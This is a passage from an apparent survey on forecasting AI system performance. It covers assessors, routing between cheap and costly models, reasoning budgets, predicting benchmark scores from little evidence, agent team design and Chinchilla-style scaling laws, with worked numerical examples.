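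So far the example has ignored the cost of running the system. An anticipative forecast avoids that cost on every rejected request, while a reactive check requires running the system on every request. If a run costs 0.2, the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.15 with an anticipative assessor, and to 0.05 with a reactive check that sorts requests equally well. But a reactive check usually sorts better. If it produced halves with success rates of 98% and 62%, the gain would be 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the anticipative assessor. The success rate in the accepted half would be three percentage points higher, which is enough to outweigh the cost of running twice as many requests. When errors are expensive compared with computing, running the system first and checking afterwards will therefore often be better.

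### Accuracy-rejection curves

The costs B and C are often hard to state, and they differ between users. An accuracy-rejection curve describes an assessor without them. Test requests are rejected one by one, starting with the lowest forecast probability, and the curve plots the system's accuracy on the remaining requests against the share rejected. In the example, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% once half of the requests are rejected, then stays flat because the assessor's forecasts don't distinguish among the rest. A useless assessor would produce a flat curve throughout.

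The *predictably valid region* is one point on this curve: the largest share of requests that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level. A less accurate system can have a larger region than a more accurate one if its failures are easier to predict. For example, a system that is right 75% of the time has a region of 79% at 5% error if its assessor predicts every failure, while a system that is right 85% of the time has no region at that level if its assessor predicts failures no better than chance.

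The region limits the average error, though, whereas the acceptance rule applies to each request. In the example, the region at 10% error covers 60% of requests, made up of the whole better half and a fifth of the worse half. Accepting all of them would earn nothing, because losses on the requests from the worse half cancel the gains on the rest. Accepting only the better half would earn the operator 0.25. An organisation that maximises the share of work it automates within an error limit can therefore lose all the gain the assessor made possible.

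*PredictaBoard* measures these regions for real language models. It uses the results of 41 models on individual questions to build 12 simple assessors for each model, or 492 pairs of model and assessor. Each assessor predicts success from the text of the question alone, using one of four methods to turn the text into numbers and one of three standard classifiers. The researchers trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and tested them on the rest of MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks absent from the training data.

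Most of these assessors were nearly useless. Only a few had an AUROC near 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, and many did no better than chance. The table gives the largest region among the 492 pairs.

| Errors allowed among accepted answers | Largest region on MMLU-Pro | Largest region on BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |

The best model, a version of GPT-4o, answered 75% of MMLU-Pro correctly, so without an assessor it would have had no region that met even a 20% error limit. Raising its accuracy to 80% meant rejecting only a modest share of the questions, but reaching 90% meant rejecting more than three quarters of them, and almost all of them on BBH. The best model-assessor pairs on BBH were different from the best on MMLU-Pro, so an operator could not have picked them from the MMLU-Pro results.

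These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of many pairs and the researchers chose each threshold using the test results. An operator has to set the threshold on old requests, and it may not hold for new ones. But the assessors were deliberately basic, and the models date from 2024. ADeLe's forests were considerably better at ranking GPT-4o's answers, although on different questions, and would probably give larger regions.

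People may also treat an accepted answer as a verified one. Suppose users who check every answer catch four errors in five. In the half of requests with a 95% success rate, 1% of answers would then be wrong without anyone noticing. If the assessor's approval persuades users to stop checking, that rises to 5%. Zhou and colleagues, in their framework for predictable AI, warn about this kind of over-reliance and about the opposite mistake of ignoring a system where it works. They also cite research showing that keeping a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. In their earlier survey, people often accepted wrong answers, which suggests that checking by non-experts is not a very strong safeguard. It is still better than none, and an operator who relies on it should account for users checking less when estimating the assessor's benefit.

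### Rejecting requests before running them

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to save computing in this way. It used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, for data wrangling, the work of putting dates, names, phone numbers and similar entries into one format. A user shows the model up to ten worked examples and then gives it a new entry to convert. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the target exactly.

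The assessor was a random forest that made its forecasts without GPT-3's output. Its inputs were 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether the text contained a dot or started with a digit, and facts such as the model's size. It was trained on about 194,000 graded results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. One forecast takes around 1,450 simple comparisons, while one run of the largest GPT-3 uses billions of parameters.

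Zhou and colleagues then rejected every GPT-3 request to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about 5,340 requests, or 21.7% of the total, and saved roughly the same share of the computing. Of these, 5,114 would have failed (46% of all failures) and 226 would have succeeded. Zhou and colleagues report this loss as about 1.5% of the correct answers, although their counts give 1.6%.

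The rule saved computing but did not make GPT-3 safe to rely on. By the same counts, accuracy on the requests that still went to GPT-3 rose from 55% to 69%, so almost a third of those answers were wrong. Under the acceptance formula, a threshold as low as 1% makes sense only if errors do almost no harm and the aim is to avoid wasted runs. The assessor was also too pessimistic about the requests it gave less than a 1% chance of success, since 4.2% of them would have succeeded.

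The study also allows a comparison with a reactive method, which uses the probability GPT-3 assigns to its own output as a measure of confidence. Across the four model sizes, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.929 and a Brier score of 0.110, compared with 0.916 and 0.135 for the assessor. For the largest GPT-3, the AUROC gap was wider, at 0.944 against 0.917. The assessor was therefore slightly less accurate, but its forecast is available before the model runs, so it can prevent a wasted run. An operator could use both methods, rejecting requests that are likely to fail beforehand and checking the other outputs afterwards.

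Data wrangling in 2022 was a favourable case for rejecting requests. Many prompts contained few or no worked examples, and a model that hasn't seen the desired format will predictably fail to produce it. With ten examples, the largest GPT-3 model already got almost 90% right. Models have improved greatly since then, and operators save less by rejecting requests when fewer of them are bound to fail. Work on saving money has therefore moved from deciding whether to run a model to deciding which model to run.

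### Choosing between cheap and costly models

A *router* forecasts how several models would do on a request and picks one. If model m succeeds with probability p_m and costs c_m to run, using it brings p_m(B + C) − C − c_m on average. A costly model 2 is therefore a better choice than a cheap model 1 when

(p₂ − p₁)(B + C) > c₂ − c₁

Suppose the cheap model costs 0.02 per request and the expensive one 0.30. With B = 1 and C = 9, the expensive model is worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.8 percentage points. If errors cost nothing (C = 0), it must raise it by more than 28 points. Routing therefore saves the most money on work where mistakes do little harm.

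The formula depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not on how hard the request is. If both models will fail, the operator should use the cheap one or neither. A router that forecasts only difficulty would send the request to the expensive model, and the operator would pay more and still get a wrong answer.

Some operators use a *cascade* instead of forecasting. The cheap model answers first, and the system calls the expensive model only if that answer fails a check. This reactive approach uses more information than a router has, but the operator pays for both models on every request that goes to the second.

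The obvious baseline for a router is the best single model, used for every request. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 13 leading models of 2025 on ten sets of tasks. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy of the single models. The best router, Avengers-Pro, matched it at 31.7% lower cost, and at another setting improved on its accuracy by about 4%. Avengers-Pro groups similar requests and looks up which models did well on each group. Several other routers never reached GPT-5's accuracy at any price. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% below GPT-5 in accuracy, though it chose from a different set of models.

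Avengers-Pro, which shares some authors with *LLMRouterBench*, did less well when Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested it on four other collections of requests in *When LLM Routers Overpay*. On two of them it never matched the best single model, and on the other two it saved 1% and 9%. Their own router, EquiRouter, saved between 5% and 22%, while the best savings by any competing router ranged from 1% to 13%.

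Lai, Chen and Ye also found one reason why savings are so small. As the budget per request grew, several routers sent nearly everything to the most expensive model. In one collection that model was GPT-4, although a router with perfect foresight would have used it for fewer than 20% of requests. In the same collection, 95% of requests had at least two equally good models at different prices. Training a router only to predict quality doesn't teach it to pick the cheaper of two equally good models, and the router still tends to favor whichever model is best on average. EquiRouter is trained to rank the cheaper model higher in a tie.

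*Routing Should Pay for Itself* (Lai, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings among these studies. Its router, SaveRouter, also groups similar requests, but it collects graded answers only from models that look strong or whose performance is uncertain for each group. The table compares it with a simple router that finds the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Savings are relative to the best single model, at equal quality.

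| Collection of requests | Saving, similar-requests router | Saving, SaveRouter | Requests before SaveRouter has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 62% | 77% | 5,300 |
| RouterBench | Never matches the best model | 32% | 42,600 |
| MMR-Bench (text and images) | 0% | 22% | 18,200 |
| MixInstruct | 2% | 6% | 1.23 million |

Much of the 77% saving is due to the collection, since the simple router saved 62% there. Li and colleagues measured a saving of only 31.7% on the same collection, so the result must depend heavily on the choice of candidate models and test requests. In all these studies, the researchers used the test results to find the cheapest setting that matched the best model, which an operator cannot do in advance. SaveRouter's test requests also came from the same sources as its training requests. A saving of 5% to 30% is probably more realistic than 77%, and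 for some workloads it will be zero.

Much of what routers achieve doesn't require forecasting single requests. In a second experiment, with 20 small models, Li and colleagues calculated how well a router would do if it knew only which set of tasks a question belonged to and always used the best model for that set. The leading routers came close to this figure. They seem to gain mainly by distinguishing mathematics from code, which requires only forecasts about classes of tasks. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers chose one of those models less than 25% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

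### When the models change

A router is trained on graded answers from particular models, so its training data goes out of date when those models are replaced. For the last column of the table, Lai, Bian and colleagues divide the cost of collecting the training answers by the saving per request to find how many requests it takes to recover the money. At 10,000 requests a day, SaveRouter would pay for itself within a day on LLMRouterBench but would take four months on MixInstruct. If a provider replaced the main models after three months, the operator in the MixInstruct case would have lost money. The real wait would be longer, because the calculation leaves out the cost of grading the answers and training the router.

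Some routers still partly work after the models they choose between are replaced. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews the evidence on RouteLLM, a router trained on people's preferences between the answers of a strong and a weak model. RouteLLM still worked when the researchers switched to a new pair of models without retraining the router, but it worked less well the more the new pair's strengths differed from the old pair's. The formula above implies that the operator also has to reset the cutoff whenever the price gap changes, even if the quality of both models stays the same.

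Ageing can also be hard to notice when a rule rejects requests. If an update raised success in the worse half of the earlier example from 65% to 92%, those requests would become worth accepting, and an operator who kept rejecting them would forgo a gain of 0.10 per request received. But rejected requests produce no outcomes, so the operator's records would not show the improvement. The operator can detect it by letting through a small random share of the requests the rule would reject and grading the results. An update that makes the system worse on accepted requests does more damage, but the operator can see it in the recorded outcomes.

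### Routing within an agent's task

An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one task, and a router can choose a model for each step. The savings are harder to calculate because one bad step can spoil the whole task. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) counts the cost of a failed attempt as the cheap run plus a complete second run with the most expensive model. If the cheap run costs a share *a* of the expensive one and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected saving is *p* − *a*. An agent that costs a tenth as much and succeeds 60% of the time would save 50%, while one that succeeds 8% of the time would cost 2% more than using the expensive model from the start. This calculation assumes that somebody notices each failure, and it leaves out the harm from errors that go undetected.

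At the prices in *TwinRouterBench*, using a middle-priced model on three typical steps where the cheapest would have been enough changed the saving by less than 4%. Choosing too weak a model, however, can make the whole run fail. A router for agents should therefore choose the next more expensive model when its forecast is uncertain, unless the middle-priced model costs much more than it did in this test.

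### Deciding how long to reason

A reasoning model can generate a few dozen or many thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it answers. Setting this budget in advance is like routing between several versions of the same model, and it again requires a forecast of how much the extra tokens would raise the chance of success. Suppose longer reasoning raises that chance from 98% to 99% on one problem, from 40% to 80% on a second, and from 2% to 4% on a third. The extra tokens should go to the second problem, but a rule that gave most of them to the hardest problem would waste them on the third.

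In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to use the first token of its response to choose between no reasoning, brief reasoning and extended reasoning. After training on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of similar problems, stayed close to that of the original model. On the easier school arithmetic of GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens. The shorter modes were more accurate than the extended one, as one would expect if the model used extended reasoning for harder problems. The savings were largest on easy problems, so they would be smaller for a workload of mostly hard ones.

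Simple baselines are hard to beat here too. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small network that predicts from a model's internal state how much reasoning a question needs. Allocating tokens by these forecasts worked better than giving every question the same number when the average budget was very tight, between 16 and 96 tokens per question, but worse at larger budgets. With more tokens available, equal shares are already enough for most questions, so reallocating tokens helps less, and a forecast that is too low can still cut off an answer that would have been right.

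Models have particular trouble when several questions share one token budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models a list of questions, the points for each and a total number of tokens, and found that the models rationed the tokens poorly. In *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), an untrained model used too many tokens on the first problems and left too few for the later ones. The researchers then trained it to predict how many tokens each problem would need before solving it, and used reinforcement learning to improve how it divided the budget. The trained model kept more tokens for the later problems and scored higher, but it still sometimes underestimated how many an early problem would need and ran out before answering the last one.

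## Predicting a system's score on a new task from little evidence

A hospital that wants an AI system to summarise referral letters has to choose one before it has many graded summaries. It needs to estimate each candidate's success rate on the new work, but doesn't yet need to predict which summaries will be wrong. It could grade a small sample, but the estimate would be imprecise. If a system is right 70% of the time, its success rate in a sample will typically be off by about 16 percentage points with eight answers and about 5 with 100. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence available before anyone grades an answer, such as the system's name, a description of the task, or the system's scores on other benchmarks.

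### The NeurIPS competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, measures how much such evidence helps. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each team submits a program that reads a question and a description of an AI system, then estimates the probability that the system answered correctly. The description includes the system's name, developer, release date, reasoning setting and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The questions come from hidden benchmarks, and the program can neither run the system nor search the web.

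The program may, however, see a few of the system's graded answers. For each system and benchmark, the organisers randomly split the questions into two halves, one for learning and one for scoring. Questions from the learning half arrive one at a time, and the program either reveals the grade or skips the question for good. The organisers then score its forecasts on the other half after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed grades. If Bₙ is the Brier score after n grades, the final score is

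ALC = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

The area under the learning curve (ALC) is the average height of a curve that plots the Brier score against log₂(n + 1), which spaces the six budgets evenly. Lower is again better. In an invented example from the organisers, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no grades to 0.09 with 31, and the ALC is 0.140. Forecasts made with three grades or fewer carry half the weight, so a good starting guess helps more than a method that needs 30 grades to work.

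Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* that in some tasks a recorded 1 means an attack on the system succeeded, not that the system did well. A program that predicts more 1s for stronger systems could get its predictions backwards on these tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* set a deadline of 20 November 2026 for entries. In early December, the organisers' competition page did not yet list any winners, but two teams had described their methods by then. Ergun and colleagues start from a weak assumption based on public results, while the other team starts by asking a language model.

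### What a language model can guess from a name

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict what share of a benchmark's questions a given system would answer correctly. The prompt contained a description of the system, up to eight sample questions, and eight examples of other systems with their measured accuracy.

The team measured the value of Claude's guess as a number of graded answers. Someone who grades n random answers and finds k correct can estimate the accuracy as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 50% and moves towards the observed share. The guess is worth the smallest n at which this estimate is as accurate as Claude's. On 277 system-benchmark pairs from the competition's public data, the guess had a root-mean-square error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for always saying 50%. It was therefore worth four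 graded answers, with a 90% interval from zero to ten. On 400 pairs from benchmarks that the team downloaded after its final entry, the errors were 0.13 and 0.25, and the guess was worth eight. Accuracies in the second set were further from 50%, so a good guess could improve more on always saying 50%.

The system's name provided almost all the useful information. Given only the name and some sample questions, Claude correctly picked the better of two systems 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% with the full description. In a separate test, Claude, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each picked the better system in 77% to 80% of pairs, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system.

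Claude was much worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. On four of five large benchmarks, its guesses explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The fifth, a set of fact-recall questions, was an exception. A guess like this can therefore help the hospital choose a system, but not decide which summaries a doctor should check. For that, the hospital would need an assessor trained on many graded answers, such as ADeLe's.

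### Combining the guess with graded answers

Shan and colleagues treat the guess as if it were four graded answers. They first pull Claude's guess q a quarter of the way towards 50%, because squared error heavily penalises a confident guess that turns out wrong:

m = 0.5 + 0.75 (q − 0.5)

After n graded answers, of which k are correct, the forecast is

p = (k + 4m) / (n + 4)

Suppose Claude guesses 80%, so m is 72.5%. The table uses an invented sequence of graded answers to compare the forecast with one that starts from 50% and gives that starting value the same weight.

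| Answers graded | Correct so far | Weight of the guess | Forecast starting from Claude's guess | Forecast starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 57% | 70.0% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 4 | 36% | 62.7% | 54.5% |
| 15 | 9 | 21% | 62.6% | 57.9% |
| 31 | 18 | 11% | 59.7% | 57.1% |

The two forecasts start 22.5 points apart and end less than 3 points apart. The full predictor, which also uses other evidence, behaved similarly. In simulated competition runs, the guess lowered the predictor's Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221, but made little difference after about seven answers. The ALC therefore fell only from 0.201 to 0.194. Claude's ratings of each question's difficulty lowered the ALC by only 0.002 on their own.

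Shan and colleagues had used the benchmarks in these simulations to develop their method, so the results may make it look better than it is. On eight benchmarks they had set aside, the guess improved the first forecast on five and worsened it on three, and its average effect on the ALC was indistinguishable from zero. The guess did better in the competition's trial runs. Across 39 pairs of systems and hidden benchmarks, it reduced the error in 33, and the Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, a fifth lower than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

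### Newer systems and benchmarks

A language model's training data includes information about older systems and their scores, so its predictions should be worse for systems released after that data ends. Shan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in June 2024. For systems released before then, GPT-4.1 ordered pairs correctly 21 percentage points more often than ranking by release date did. For later systems, it was correct 4 points less often than ranking by release date.

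Opus 5.5, whose training data ends in June 2026, still beat release dates by 8 points on 44 newer systems. But it was only 3 points better than a simple statistical model that used the developer, the release date and parts of the name such as "mini" or "pro", and that difference could be due to chance. Its lead over release dates came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against other developers' systems. Within either group, it did no better than release dates.

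New benchmarks cause a similar problem. On eight benchmarks released after June 2026, Opus's guesses explained 49% of the variation between systems, but release dates alone explained 35%. Opus's share of correctly ordered pairs was only 2 percentage points higher than that of release dates. A buyer comparing this month's models on a new kind of work should probably not treat such a guess as equivalent to four graded answers. For the newest systems, published scores on other benchmarks predicted the order best, getting 83% of pairs right.

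### Filling in missing benchmark scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use such scores to predict the missing ones. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the cells in the table, and built a program called BenchPress to estimate the rest. It first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, and then puts all benchmarks on a common scale. The prediction for model m on benchmark b is

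average + offset of m + offset of b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model's offset is higher if the model usually scores well, and the benchmark's offset is higher if most models do well on it. The remaining terms allow for models being better at some kinds of task than others, using two fitted numbers for the model (u₁ and u₂) and two for the benchmark (v₁ and v₂).

So few scores are enough because benchmarks overlap heavily in what they measure. In every complete block of the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The first is general capability, and the second separates strength in areas such as coding and long documents from strength in areas such as web search and competition mathematics.

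When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 models using only data from older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure makes BenchPress look more accurate than it is, because known scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median over all 30 is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 that BenchPress had to predict. The same counting rule lowers the error in their main result, which is that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.9 points. They also chose those five using the same table of scores.

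Published scores for the same model and benchmark can differ by more than 5 points depending on the harness, so an error of 4.6 points may be close to the best anyone can do with public data. That is accurate enough for many comparisons. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. The predictions are less reliable for models unlike any others in the table and for benchmarks with few scores.

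Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of similar models and asked it to make the same predictions. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. So some of its advantage came from what it had already learned about those models and benchmarks, which would help less with new releases.

### Forecasting from a description of the task

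BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run yet, because the benchmark's column in the table is empty. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could forecast a score from a written description of the task, the data and the scoring method. They gathered 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers and removed the dataset names and any scores from the descriptions.

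On results from 2025, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for predicting the overall mean every time. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points, which was only slightly better than predicting the mean on the same questions and worse than GPT-5. To rule out remembered results, Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. With web search, its average error was 14.1 points, excluding forecasts for which it had found the paper itself.

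An error of 15 points is too large for choosing between two good systems, and the study, which had only GPT-4 and GPT-4o as targets, was not designed for that. Forecasts this rough are more useful to someone designing a benchmark, who wants to know whether a system will get nearly every answer right or nearly every answer wrong. GPT-5 was also clearly better than chance at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder. Many of the worst forecasts were too close to the score from random guessing or underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. The descriptions came from finished papers, and an early plan for a benchmark would usually leave out more details.

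### Everyday business tasks

Most companies want to know how a system will do on their own routine work, which may have little in common with public benchmarks. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on finding files, extracting facts from text, analysing spreadsheet data and querying databases. The benchmark had 19 task templates, each with 30 randomised versions, and most models attempted the full set eight times.

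Published benchmark scores were a poor guide to results on Roig's tasks. According to its developers, the small model Qwen3-4B beats the older and much larger Qwen2.5-72B on tests of mathematics, coding and tool use. On Roig's tasks it scored 37.8%, or 50.5% with reasoning turned on, while the older model scored 71.1%. Even the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku second from last, although the model was near the top on Roig's tasks. The index did correctly identify the best and worst models. For the 18 models that also had scores on the telecoms part of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the rank correlation between those scores and Roig's works out at about 0.06, which is almost no relationship.

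Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company developing this set of tasks as a standard for businesses. Most of the models were open models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest systems of the time were missing. The τ²-bench scores ranged only from 10% to 35%, so chance could have changed the order of the models. Still, the results are compatible with those of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose table contains tests for which developers and leaderboard operators choose to publish scores. If none of those tests measures a weakness, it would not show up in either of their two factors.

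In Roig's data, Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off scored 32% on τ²-bench and Llama 4 Maverick scored 18%, but on the spreadsheet tasks Qwen3-14B got one answer right out of 720 and Maverick got 387. Grading five answers from each would almost certainly have shown five failures for Qwen3-14B, a result Maverick would produce only about 2% of the time. This suggests that a company can use published scores to draw up a shortlist, then grade a few answers from each system on its own work. A few answers won't separate systems that perform about equally well. Even with 31 graded answers from each of two systems that succeed about 70% of the time, the measured gap between them will typically be off by about 12 points.

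### Choosing an agent design

An engineer building an agent system must also decide whether to use one agent or a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers together. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team lets the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines the two. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools and a matched computing budget, and tested 260 configurations using up to nine models and six benchmarks.

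The best design depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different sources at the same time, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In PlanCraft, a planning test set in Minecraft where each step depends on the one before, an independent team lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and measures of how the team coordinates. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success rate. A simpler formula using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures added very little to forecasts of the success rate itself.

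The formula was better at choosing a design. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula that used only the model's capability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the researchers had already fitted the formula to other results from each one. Choosing whichever design had worked best on the same benchmark might have done nearly as well. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates poorly, so an engineer with a new kind of task can't expect it to pick the best design 87% of the time.

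Their results also suggest a simpler rule, which is to stay with one agent if it already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the single agent averaged 52% and every kind of team did worse. But on a set of common office tasks, the single agent averaged 63% and a decentralised team 66%. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on SWE-bench and one other benchmark, so each of those results is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Still, applying the rule only requires testing one agent first, and it can save an engineer from building a team that is unlikely to help.

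### Matching systems to workplace tasks

Employers often have a system and want to know which tasks to give it, but many jobs have no graded examples of the work. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what a system is good at with what employees think a task requires.

For the first part, they used rubrics like ADeLe's to label the demands of 19,535 benchmark questions, and estimated each system's capabilities from which questions it answered correctly. They began with 18 capabilities, dropped two on which the labelling models disagreed, and merged the rest into eight groups because hard questions tend to demand several at once. For the second part, 410 employees in six types of job chose their five most important work activities. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among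 the five capabilities they thought mattered most.

The suitability score is a weighted geometric mean, in which each capability level θ is raised to the power of its share of the points w:

S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₖ^wₖ

Suppose employees give planning 50 points, language 30 and memory 20. One system has levels of 20 for planning, 20 for language and 5 for memory, and another has 15 for all three. Their scores are almost equal, at 15.2 and 15.0. But suppose the job needs memory at level 2 of the rubric, which is a difficulty of e², or about 7.4, on this scale. The first system's memory is too low, so it may fail regularly, while the second has enough of everything. The scores don't reflect this difference because the points measure how much a capability matters, but not how much of it the task requires.

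Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparative score rather than a probability of success, and recommend using it to choose which tasks to pilot. They profiled six AI systems and found more variation across capabilities than across model families. They also found that work activities relied on much the same core capabilities. If so, a system that scores well for one activity will tend to score well for most others, and an employer may learn little more from the separate scores than from a general ranking of the systems.

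## Predicting a model before it is trained

A developer planning a new model has no test results to work from. It can only train much smaller models in the same way, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the planned size. This works well for forecasting how accurately the finished model will predict text, but much less well for forecasting which tasks it will be able to do.

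### The loss formula

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* is the log-loss from Carlini's game, averaged over the tokens of a text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Perplexity, which some people propose as a measure for capping frontier models, is e raised to the loss.

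A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the most widely used one:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

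Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and adjusted the five constants until the formula matched the results. Their fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and obtained constants that fit much better:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

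### One extrapolation, worked through

By 2022, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with about the same amount of computation. The table applies the corrected formula to both designs and to a small model of the kind used for fitting.

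| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | E | Size term | Data term | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.8172 | 0.3572 | 0.3557 | 2.5301 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

For Chinchilla, 70 billion raised to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, and 482.01 divided by that is 0.0815. The data term is calculated the same way. Gopher has the smaller size term, but it was trained on so much less text that its data term is nearly twice as large as Chinchilla's. Chinchilla used slightly more compute by this count, but cutting its training text to match Gopher's compute would raise its forecast loss only to 1.978.

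When Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. Even a gap of 0.026 in loss matters at this scale, because the curve is nearly flat. By the same formula, a well-proportioned model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's computing power.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

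Gopher had the wrong proportions partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the budget make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers built very large models on this advice. The trend was real, but it came from badly set-up experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the error partly to the pilot runs, which all used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of how long they trained. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

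Besiroglu and colleagues found that the software settings used for the 2022 fit made the fitting procedure stop too early. This mistake also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with computing power. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed from the published chart that the interval should have been more than forty times wider. The corrected fit still supports the main recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, as do two other methods in the original study. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that one ratio works at many sizes because α and β are almost equal, so the budget nearly cancels out of the formula for the best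 ratio.

The constant E causes the most trouble in forecasts far beyond the pilot runs, because no pilot run's loss gets close enough to E to measure it directly. But leaving E out makes forecasts worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a formula without E predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model, and that including E cut the error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22% to 6%. When E is included, it has to be estimated together with the other constants, and quite different combinations of values can fit the pilot runs equally well.

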